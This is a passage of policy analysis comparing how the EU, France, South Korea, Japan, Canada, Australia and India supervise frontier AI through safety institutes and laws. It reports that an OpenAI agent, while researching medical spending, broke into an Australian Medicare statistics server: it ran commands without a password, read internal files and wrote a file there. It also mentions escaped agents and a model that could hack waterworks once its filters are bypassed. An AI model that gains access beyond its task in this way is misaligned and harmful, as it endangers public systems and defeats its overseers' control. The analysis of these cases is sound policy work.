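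Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung all helped lead the drafting of the Code, and the European Commission lists all three as members of its scientific panel. They may well be among the best people for both jobs, but if the Code turns out to have missed a danger, some of the people who drafted it will be among those advising the Commission on that danger.

### Staff and testing capacity

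The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). AISI has more than 100 technical staff and no enforcement duties. The AI Office as a whole had 60 employees in 2024 and expected to grow to more than 140, according to the encyclopedia entry *European Artificial Intelligence Office*, but many of them do work other than evaluating models.

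Reading the replies from dozens of companies would alone keep 36 people busy. If a few of them then had to test a model, prepare a case against its developer and defend that case in court, they would have little time left for other companies' models. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Outside experts can help, but there are few of them. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it has to consider any contract the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. The private evaluators with the most experience of frontier models often got it by working for the companies that build them, so judging independence strictly would exclude some of the best candidates.

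The Commission's legal right to access models is therefore much stronger than its capacity to test them, while AISI has more testers but no right of access.

### One institution as investigator and judge

The Commission proposed the Act, writes the detailed procedures, investigates companies, decides whether they have broken the law and sets the fines. The AI Office is a department of the Commission and answers to the commissioners, who are politicians and also negotiate with the American government over trade. Critics worry that the Commission could go easy on American companies to avoid a trade dispute, or pursue them to look tough.

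Any large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could bring pressure from the American government. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Later that month the Trump administration barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States.

The AI Office also supports the development and adoption of trustworthy AI, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. This job can conflict with enforcement, because an official who wants European hospitals to use more AI may be slow to withdraw a model that many of them rely on.

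The Commission's defenders can point to competition law, where it has both investigated and judged cases for decades and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The courts sometimes overrule it, as they did when they annulled its €1.06 billion fine on the chipmaker Intel. But the final judgment in that case came in 2024, fifteen years after the fine, and a frontier model would be obsolete after such a long delay.

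Courts are also better at stopping an unfair fine than at making a reluctant Commission investigate. The scientific panel could help, because its members can send an alert without a politician's approval. But members must keep their work confidential, so the public might never learn that the Commission had ignored an alert. The AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser, and he is also on the list of panel members, which makes the panel less clearly independent of the office.

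The EU does more to separate science from politics when it regulates medicines. The European Medicines Agency assesses a new drug and publishes its assessment, and the Commission then decides whether to authorise the drug. An independent AI agency could do the same for models, and the Commission would have to explain in public why it had rejected the agency's advice. The usual British argument for separate bodies is that companies are more open with testers who can't punish them. That is harder to assess in the EU. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, found the AI Office very cooperative before August 2026, but its powers have been in force for only four months.

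### The Digital Omnibus

The Act came under political pressure almost as soon as it passed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay important parts of it for two years. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that became known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Parliament and the Council agreed on a version in May 2026 and adopted it on 8 July.

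The main effect was to delay the rules on high-risk AI. Rules for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The legislators also softened companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI.

The official reasons for the delay, given in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), were that technical standards and national enforcement bodies weren't ready. Those problems were real. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for enforcing the Act. But companies had also asked for a delay, and governments that had missed their own deadline had little reason to refuse.

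The rules on general-purpose models kept their August 2026 date, and the AI Office gained the power to supervise AI products whose developer also built the underlying model, such as a chatbot from OpenAI, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can also carry out on-site inspections for these products. National authorities kept responsibility for some areas, including law enforcement, border control and financial institutions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the original proposal as further centralising enforcement.

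Legislators also added prohibitions on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Political pressure weakened the rules that affected thousands of European businesses, but the rules for a few developers, most of them American, stayed in place.

Supervision of frontier models may still weaken if the same staff have to do the new work. Parliament and the Council said the AI Office should have enough people and money, but left the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process.

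The amendments took nearly eight months, with debates and votes in public. In Britain and the United States, ministers changed their institutes' names and tasks by announcement. European politicians can still weaken the AI Act, but only if both Parliament and the Council agree.

### France's institute

France has a safety institute of the more usual kind, with no regulatory power. The French government created the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) in January 2025, shortly before hosting an international AI summit. INESIA is not a separate legal body. It coordinates the work of four existing organisations: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government unit of experts on digital regulation. The prime minister's national security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for business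 oversee it.

Like AISI, INESIA needs the developer's consent to test a closed frontier model before release. The French parliament couldn't solve this by making INESIA the enforcer of the AI Act's rules on models, because the Act reserves that role for the Commission.

INESIA still has work that the AI Office can't take over. The Act doesn't cover national security, so the French government needs its own experts to judge, for example, whether the army should use a particular model. They can also help French regulators check AI products.

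INESIA's lack of power matters less than AISI's because France is in the EU. If INESIA's testers found that a model on the French market could help someone attack the electricity grid, a French regulator could ask the Commission to investigate. The AI Office could then demand the developer's records and test the model, and the Commission could order the developer to withdraw it.

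## South Korea and Japan: institutes alongside a national AI law

South Korea and Japan each have a safety institute and a national AI statute. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, names the institute and places safety duties on companies that build the largest models. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does neither. Companies face no penalty under the Act for ignoring the government's advice on AI, though the government now wants to change that.

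### What the Korean Act gives the institute

The Korean government opened its institute in November 2024, inside a state-funded electronics research institute. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that this was a month before the National Assembly passed the Act, so the government did not need a statute to create the institute.

Article 12 of the Act lets the science minister operate the institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing AI risks, researching how to evaluate them, working with institutes abroad and helping to carry out the Act's safety duties. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, sums up the job as evaluating risk and developing standards.

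A minister can't remove one of the institute's statutory tasks or rename it without going back to the assembly. The US commerce secretary did both to the American centre with an announcement. The statute also helps the ministry ask for money, because the ministry can point to work that legislators approved. But Article 12 permits the minister to run an institute without requiring it, so a minister who disliked the institute could still let it shrink.

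The Act doesn't give the institute a right to examine anyone's model. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, proposed amending Article 12 to let the institute test AI systems already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. Britain's AISI does much of this without a statute.

The science minister also enforces the Act and coordinates AI policy, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The institute's findings therefore have a short route to someone who can act on them, unlike AISI's. But the same minister is supposed to help Korean AI companies grow, and so may not welcome a finding that one of their models is dangerous.

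### Who writes the details

The assembly left the threshold for the safety duties to a presidential decree, which the science ministry drafts and legislators don't vote on. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations used in training, the same as California's.

A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the minister. Developers in the EU had been under similar duties since August 2025, although Korean officials described Korea's as a world first, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

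Unusually, though, the Act doesn't exempt scientific research or testing before a product reaches the market, as ECIPE, a Brussels trade think tank, points out in *Korea's New AI Law*. Korean officials would therefore avoid the EU's argument over OpenAI's escaped agents, but they would still have to show that the Act applied to a test on foreign servers.

ITIF objected that compute doesn't reliably predict risk and wanted the threshold removed. It has a point, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less training compute. But a company knows how much compute it has used before it releases a model, whereas there is no agreed way to measure danger. Letting officials extend the rules to dangerous models below the threshold, as in the EU, would address much of the objection.

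The Ministry of Science and ICT held more than 70 rounds of talks with industry, academics, civil society and other ministries before the first draft of the decree, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. The public comment period ran from 12 November to 22 December 2025, according to the ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. Two days after it closed, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted. Most of the bargaining had presumably happened before the comment period.

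The ministry's guidelines rank below the decree and include one on the safety of advanced AI. The institute's statutory tasks include helping with the safety duties, so its research is most likely to affect companies through this guideline. But the ministry issues the guidelines as its own, and outsiders can't easily tell which parts came from the institute.

The institute has mostly tested models with partners. In 2025 it joined an exercise by members of the international network to test AI agents in several languages, and it helped assess a language model from the Korean company Kakao. This is useful practice, but Kakao's model was far too small for the safety duties to apply.

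### Orders, small fines and a grace period

South Korea's science ministry can demand data from a company, inspect it, and order it to correct a breach or suspend a service. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* lists four grounds for a fine: failing to appoint a local representative, failing to notify users, refusing an inspection, or ignoring a corrective order. Neglecting the safety duties isn't on the list, so a developer that never assessed its model's risks would face a fine only if it also ignored an order to do so.

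For now the ministry mostly doesn't impose fines. The International Trade Administration, the American government's export promotion agency, describes a grace period of at least one year, during which the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. AlgeriaTech gives a firm end date of 22 January 2027 and stresses that the ministry can still investigate and issue orders. The ministry does have those legal powers, but it has said it will rarely use them, and it could extend the grace period past January because the period is "at least one year".

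A grace period makes sense for a small firm that isn't sure how to label AI-generated pictures. It suits frontier models less well, because the best time to deal with a dangerous ability is before it hurts anyone, and the exception seems to be written for harm that has already happened.

*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, accused the government of neutralising the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quoted ministry documents that described the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". However, Yoo reported that the ministry rejected calls for a full moratorium, which would have suspended the obligations, and promised flexible enforcement instead.

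### Why almost everyone voted for it

The assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions, according to weirdquery's repost of a Korean newspaper report, *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared* (2025). President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law three weeks earlier, and the parties agreed on little that month. The opposition Democratic Party had enough seats to pass a bill alone.

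The bill's contents help to explain the vote. Legislators had merged 19 bills into one, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. The merged bill combined safety rules with state support for research, training data and data centres, so members who wanted industrial policy and those who wanted regulation could both vote for it. It also left the most contentious details to the decree.

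That choice let the next president shape much of the law's practical effect without asking the assembly to amend it. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party took office in June 2025 wanting to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. His government drafted the decree under the slogan "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. It also renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, which IAPP took as a sign that growth had replaced oversight as the priority.

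Industry still complained about other parts of the Act, mainly its vague definition of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that could endanger life or basic rights, and its requirement to label AI-generated content. Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, and three other civil society groups said the Act protected "users", meaning the hospitals and banks that buy AI systems, but did little for the patients and borrowers those systems affect. The ministry has answered most complaints by saying it will clarify the guidelines as it goes along.

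South Korean legislators introduced nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. A bill from the conservative Kim Sung-won would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Kim Hyun, a Democrat, wants companies to set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance. Other bills would relax the Act, for instance by dropping the labelling requirement when someone has used AI only to adjust a picture's colours. In early August all nine were still at the committee or public notice stage.

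### Japan's headquarters and its law without penalties

Japan's legislature, the Diet, passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 main articles, most of which tell the government to fund research, share computing facilities, train people or write guidelines.

The Act creates an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters made up of the whole cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, and the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies. It drafts a national AI plan and coordinates the ministries. It can request documents and explanations from public bodies and ask private companies for help, but it can't fine companies that refuse.

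The two articles that matter most to companies carry no penalties. Under Article 7, businesses that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with the government's measures. Under Article 16, the government gathers information, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice.

Japan's Cabinet Office had explained the preference for voluntary guidelines in a May 2024 paper. The office hoped AI would ease the labour shortage in an ageing country, expected statutes to lag behind the technology, and feared that detailed rules would hold back innovation. Soon after the institute opened that February, members of the governing Liberal Democratic Party had outlined a stricter option, a "responsible AI" law under which the state would designate frontier developers, make them report on their safety systems and penalise those that didn't comply.

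The outline argued for doing so on the grounds that, if something went wrong with an American model, the developer would deal first with the American and European authorities that had legal powers over it. Japan would learn the details later, and harm might spread in the meantime.

By the time Japan's government introduced its AI bill in 2025, the ruling coalition had lost its majority in the lower house and needed opposition votes to pass any law. A bill that promoted AI and imposed no penalties was presumably much easier to pass. It also fitted the long-standing Japanese practice of administrative guidance, in which officials ask companies to do things they have no legal duty to do. Since 1993 the law has forbidden officials to punish a refusal, but companies usually agree, partly because they will need the same ministry's goodwill for a licence or subsidy later.

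### What a guide does when nobody enforces it

The Act doesn't mention Japan's institute. IPA, an agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, has housed the institute's secretariat since 2024 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute, along with five research or technical bodies. A council led by the Cabinet Office considers government policy on AI safety, and the institute's steering committee looks after projects. The institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also the group chief data officer of Sompo, a large insurer.

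Because twelve ministries are involved, no single minister can easily redirect the institute, and its findings can reach the police, the health ministry and the defence ministry. But none of the twelve has a clear duty to act on a test result.

Much of the institute's output consists of guides. One covers what to examine when evaluating an AI system, and another covers red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Others cover data quality, incidents and how to run the office of a chief AI officer. The guides can change what companies do. If a hospital buying a diagnostic chatbot writes the red-teaming guide into the contract, the seller has a legal duty to the hospital to follow it, though none to the state. Companies can also use a guide to show a court or an insurer that they took reasonable care.

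This works best for products with a careful buyer, and less well for a frontier model that millions of people use through a website. None of those users can negotiate the contract, and the worst harm may fall on people who never used the model.

In December 2025 the institute had about 30 staff. The governing party's urgent proposal to strengthen it, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (自由民主党, 2025), called for 60 staff, with AISI as the benchmark, and for salaries above the civil service scale. The party also wanted the world's leading developers to commission the institute to evaluate their models before release.

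By the following summer, ministers also wanted the institute to do more. They revised their AI plan after only six months, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the risk of cyberattacks in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), they promised to recruit more experts and to evaluate frontier models that might threaten national security. More than two years after the institute opened, they also promised to set up "mechanisms" for using the results in rules and guidelines.

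### A hacking risk in Seoul and in Tokyo

Suppose university researchers discover in mid-December 2026 that an American company's model can take over the control software of many waterworks if a user bypasses its filters. The company trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and sells it in both South Korea and Japan. Nobody has attacked a waterworks yet.

In South Korea, the case might go like this:

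1. The model is above the threshold, so the company should already have assessed its risks and sent the results to the science ministry. Officials check whether it considered this one.
2. The ministry contacts the company's representative in Seoul. Large foreign developers have to appoint one, as Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported.
3. The ministry asks the institute to repeat the researchers' test. The institute can use the public version like any customer, but needs the company's agreement to get a version without filters.
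4. If the company disputes the result, the ministry can open an investigation and demand its records. Because of the grace period, officials first have to decide whether a threat to the water supply counts as serious social harm when nobody has been hurt.
5. The ministry can order the company to fix the problem or suspend the service in South Korea.
6. If the company ignores the order, it risks a fine of up to 30 million won once the grace period ends. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about a minute.

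In Japan, the company has not filed a risk assessment because the AI Promotion Act doesn't require one. The institute can test the public version and ask AISI what it knows. Officials can request the company's records under Article 16, and the company is supposed to cooperate. If it does, they can advise it to strengthen its filters, but the Act gives them no further power over a company that doesn't cooperate. They can still warn the waterworks and use other laws to make the waterworks protect themselves.

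A sensible company would probably fix the filters quickly in both countries, since it would not want to be known for poisoning a city's water. The difference between the two laws matters more when a company thinks the officials are wrong or a fix will cost too much. Even then, the fine is too small to matter, so South Korea's advantage comes from the suspension order and the publicity around it.

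### Japan's proposed penalties

Some companies refused to cooperate with the Japanese government's inquiries under Article 16, according to a November 2026 outline by a working group in Japan's Cabinet Office. The outline didn't name the companies.

At the group's first meeting, on 28 October, members said Article 16 worked in some respects and not in others, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language news report *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). They asked whether officials should be able to demand a report when harm is only likely, since the article's provision on analysing cases assumes that someone's rights have already been harmed. Others were wary of using an AI law for problems that privacy law or industry rules already cover.

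Under the outline of 18 November, the law would require providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer government requests for information. It would also introduce penalties, give the institute a larger role, and let the government make recommendations and issue orders. The outline is aimed at cyberattacks, terrorism using chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and models that behave in unexpected ways. It would cover foreign services used to a certain extent in Japan.

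According to 日本時事新聞, a company would be punished only for refusing to report or to do what the government then told it to do, not simply for failing to take safety measures. This resembles the Korean system. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for a company that disobeys an order, some 30 times the Korean maximum, and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also reports that officials could inspect companies and that the institute would assess whether their safeguards were adequate. The working group's outline had not specified the size of the penalties.

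The group heard differing views from six companies, three Japanese and three American. Anthropic called voluntary efforts by developers insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier models, with a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy every country. Google asked Japan to avoid duties that apply before release and to limit incident reports to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, worried about trade secrets and about rules that would bind Japanese companies while foreign ones escaped.

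Much of this went into the outline, which promises consistency with foreign laws, care with trade secrets and coverage of foreign services. It also rejects regulating AI development or use as such, and keeps the policy of promoting both. The working group's seven members are three professors, two lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. None of the six organisations it questioned was a consumer or human rights group, which may be one reason the outline concentrates on catastrophes and leaves everyday harms to existing law.

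Google's request bears on an institute's central purpose. If companies have to report only actual damage, the government will learn of an attack on a waterworks only after it happens. The outline goes further than Google wanted, because it would let officials collect information when serious harm is likely but has not yet happened.

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill along these lines, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Faisal expects the bill to reach the Diet in the session that opens in January 2027. The drafters still have to decide how capable a model must be before the duties apply. One view at the first meeting was that Japan should measure models' abilities as well as compute, because the compute needed for a given ability will keep falling. Measuring abilities would give the institute a much more important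 job than writing guides, since the results of its tests could determine which companies the law covers.

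## Canada, Australia and India: institutes created without an AI law

Canada, Australia and India each set up an AI safety institute without a national AI law. Canada's AI bill lapsed eight weeks after the country's institute opened. Australia's government consulted on mandatory rules, dropped them and announced an institute. India's government has never proposed a general AI law and doesn't think it needs one. An institute in this position can help a government decide what to legislate, or help it justify not legislating.

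### Canada: eight weeks with both

In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. A minister could have ordered a company to stop using or offering a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm.

The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so members of Parliament were expected to vote on it without knowing which systems it would cover. Critics also objected that the industry minister would enforce the law while promoting the AI industry. In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments that listed the high-impact systems and added duties for general-purpose models. A Commons committee was still working through the bill a year later.

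The safety institute moved faster than AIDA. The April 2024 budget promised C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$50 million for the institute, according to *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, a commentary from the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto. The commentary suggested that the safety institute might combine research with regulation, as the EU's AI Office does, because AIDA resembled the EU's approach. The safety institute could then compel access to models or even block a release, but Parliament would have to pass a law first.

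The government launched the institute on 12 November 2024 and meant it to exist alongside an AI law. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced his resignation and prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and every unfinished government bill, including the AI bill. Canada was left with an institute and no AI law because of an unrelated political crisis, not because anyone had chosen one over the other.

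The C$50 million covers five years, or about C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. A small office in the industry department coordinates the work, and others do most of the research. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, received C$27 million to fund academics, while the government's National Research Council takes on projects that officials request.

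This is a sensible way for a country with strong universities to spend a small budget. It has produced mostly academic research and some joint testing with other members of the international network. But a professor with a two-year grant can't easily stop other work to test a new model at short notice, and the institute still needs the developer's consent to see a model before release.

Mark Carney's government, which took office in 2025, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. That June, Solomon said that Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation, and that AIDA would not return in its old form. But by September 2026, he was promising a tech super-regulator at a conference in Montreal (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*).

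The regulator seems to be a digital safety commission. A body with a similar name appeared in the Online Harms Act, a 2024 bill on social media that lapsed on the same day as AIDA. A regulator with that background would probably start with what chatbots tell teenagers and how platforms handle complaints. It could have strong enforcement powers and still have no right to examine a frontier model before release, unless Parliament added one.

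Solomon had also discussed an AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) reported that Carney had raised the idea with other leaders first. Canada has only one well-known developer of large models, Cohere, so it has good reason to want allies when it asks American firms for something. But, as with Burnham's planned G20 compact, each member would still need its own law to make a company comply.

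There is little public evidence that the institute's research led to either plan. It may well have advised Solomon privately.

### Australia drops its guardrails

In September 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, published ten proposed guardrails for AI in "high-risk settings". Companies would have had to test their systems, keep records and let people challenge decisions, among other things. The Australian Government (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment. One option was a new AI Act. That November a Senate committee supported a dedicated law for the whole economy. It wanted general-purpose models on the list of high-risk uses, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*.

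The Australian Government (2026) did not respond to the senators until 1 April 2026, after it had chosen another course. It announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and published a National AI Plan a week later. Existing laws would remain the foundation for regulating AI, and each regulator would deal with AI in its own field, according to the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*. The Australian Mining Review's headline, *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*, reflects the usual view of this approach.

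The institute's job is to test new AI capabilities, share its findings with ministers and regulators, and publish research. According to the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, its job also includes advising "where updates to legislation might be needed". The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* reports that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the institute would be key to identifying areas that needed more regulation. So on paper, at least, ministers meant it to prepare the way for legislation.

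They also promised that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", but no statute gave the institute any power over a company. If it found that a developer had lied about a product's safety, it could pass the evidence to the consumer regulator, which could sue. But it might have no regulator to report to if a model was dangerous and the developer had disclosed the danger.

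In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, the academics Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) criticised the plan as little more than "a single dot point". They noted that the government had also scrapped its own proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. That decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that ministers were delaying a law until they knew more. The institute was also slow to start. In late July, eight months after the institute was announced, Fraser (2026) described the appointment of its general manager as recent.

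That same month, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese declared an end to the "case-by-case approach", and the opposition said he was creating more bureaucracy, according to FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026). He set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate Australian Standards for AI, which the government expected to put into law early in 2027.

The July plans had little to do with dangerous models. The Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* dealt mostly with data centres, which would have to pay for their own power supply and save water, and with artists' control over the use of their work to train AI. The safety priorities ministers published a week later covered privacy, workplaces, online harms and unfair pricing.

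The first sign of rules for frontier models came on 18 September. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) reported that the government's draft standards included safety arrangements for these models. The journalist was pleasantly surprised, because experts had asked for such arrangements and the government had hardly mentioned them.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

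The next day the prime minister's office learned that an AI agent had already broken into one of the government's own systems.

On 19 June OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get private data from a national health statistics agency, then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the site's server without a password, read internal files and settings, and wrote a small test file there. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

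*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline of how the breach was reported, based on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament in November after a senator's request. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for tips from the public. Staff opened the message the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability four days later.

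| Delay | Days | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 | A duty to monitor agents during training and testing |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 | A deadline for reporting incidents |
| From the email to the institute and the prime minister's office | 9 | A government contact point that someone watches |

Politicians have talked mostly about the middle delay, which a reporting deadline would have shortened. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of recording the breach, as New York will require for the most serious incidents, the government would have known by 15 August. But the longest delay came before OpenAI had any record of the breach, and a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A reporting rule would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved unless companies also had a duty to monitor.

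A law would also need a low reporting threshold to cover incidents like this breach, from which Australia learned a good deal. The direct effects were minor, as Albanese said, and the breach would fall far short of California's definition of a catastrophe, so California's law might not have required anyone to report it.

The nine days inside the government are awkward for the institute, which was supposed to be the government's centre of expertise on AI but heard about the breach no earlier than the prime minister's office did. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that the procedures suited malicious hackers and weren't designed to identify something this new. Because staff weren't sure whether the incident was new, nobody considered its wider implications early on. If someone had forwarded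 the email to the institute, a specialist there might have recognised those implications within an hour.

### The regulator Australia plans

Experts called for stronger regulation soon after the breach became public in late September, according to *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026). The government said new laws from 2027 might make companies report breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

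Parliament already had a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which both houses had set up on 20 August, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October, before its final report. Members of both main parties wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report on safety. They also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting.

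The condition on training is a clever way to gain some influence over American companies, because AI companies need somewhere to build and Australia has land, sunshine and a stable government. The Rapid Review similarly recommended encouraging frontier companies to train and research in Australia to "maximise leverage" over them. But a company can escape the condition by training in Texas instead. A government that badly wants the investment may also be reluctant to attach conditions that send it elsewhere.

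On 10 November Albanese announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. It could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breached mandatory safety duties, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would do the testing. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that developers would have to assess risks, maintain security controls during development and after release, and keep disclosing their safety frameworks.

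The British business committee proposed the same division of work eight days later. In Australia, the government made the proposal and has promised a bill. If the bill passes, the regulator could penalise a developer that refuses to give the institute access. Information Age did not list a power to halt a model among the regulator's planned powers, so it may remain unclear who can stop a release.

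The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the Rapid Review, including one to consider reforming the criminal law. Several Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. Albanese didn't answer directly when reporters asked whether the company had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. Hacking offences generally require a person who intended to gain access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to do so. The review therefore suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company would be guilty if its model caused harm and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

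By late November the joint committee had published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, including one to create a safety regulator (Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). Under the government's plan, experts would test models and investigate incidents, but the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people?" The government had set aside A$29.9 million to establish the institute, less than a quarter of what AISI gets in one year.

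### India: a hub, its spokes and the laws it already has

India's IT ministry announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. It is a network with a small hub in the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The hub chooses subjects and invites universities, research institutes and companies to propose projects. The partners do the work with public money. For example, they have built tools to detect deepfakes and studied bias in AI systems.

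A network costs little, spreads expertise across a large country and suits problems that foreign institutes are unlikely to solve, such as how models behave in Indian languages. It is poorly suited to testing a frontier model at short notice, because no single team has that job. The mission originally budgeted about 20 crore rupees (200 million, or roughly $2.4 million) for "safe and trusted" AI, about 0.2% of its total, which suggests that safety was a low priority.

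The government explained its wider approach in the India AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, had concluded that India didn't need a separate AI law yet. Existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime already covered many of the harms, and the government could amend them where it found gaps. One of the committee's seven principles was "innovation over restraint". The institute would supply technical advice to a new group of senior officials from across government.

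There is a reasonable case for this. Using a cloned voice to empty someone's bank account is already fraud, so no new AI statute is needed to make it illegal. India also has many small companies that use AI and few that build frontier models, so a badly drafted law would mostly burden the small companies.

An earlier attempt to control AI releases had also made ministers cautious. In March 2024 India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get permission before offering untested AI models to the public. Start-ups protested, lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to require this, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks.

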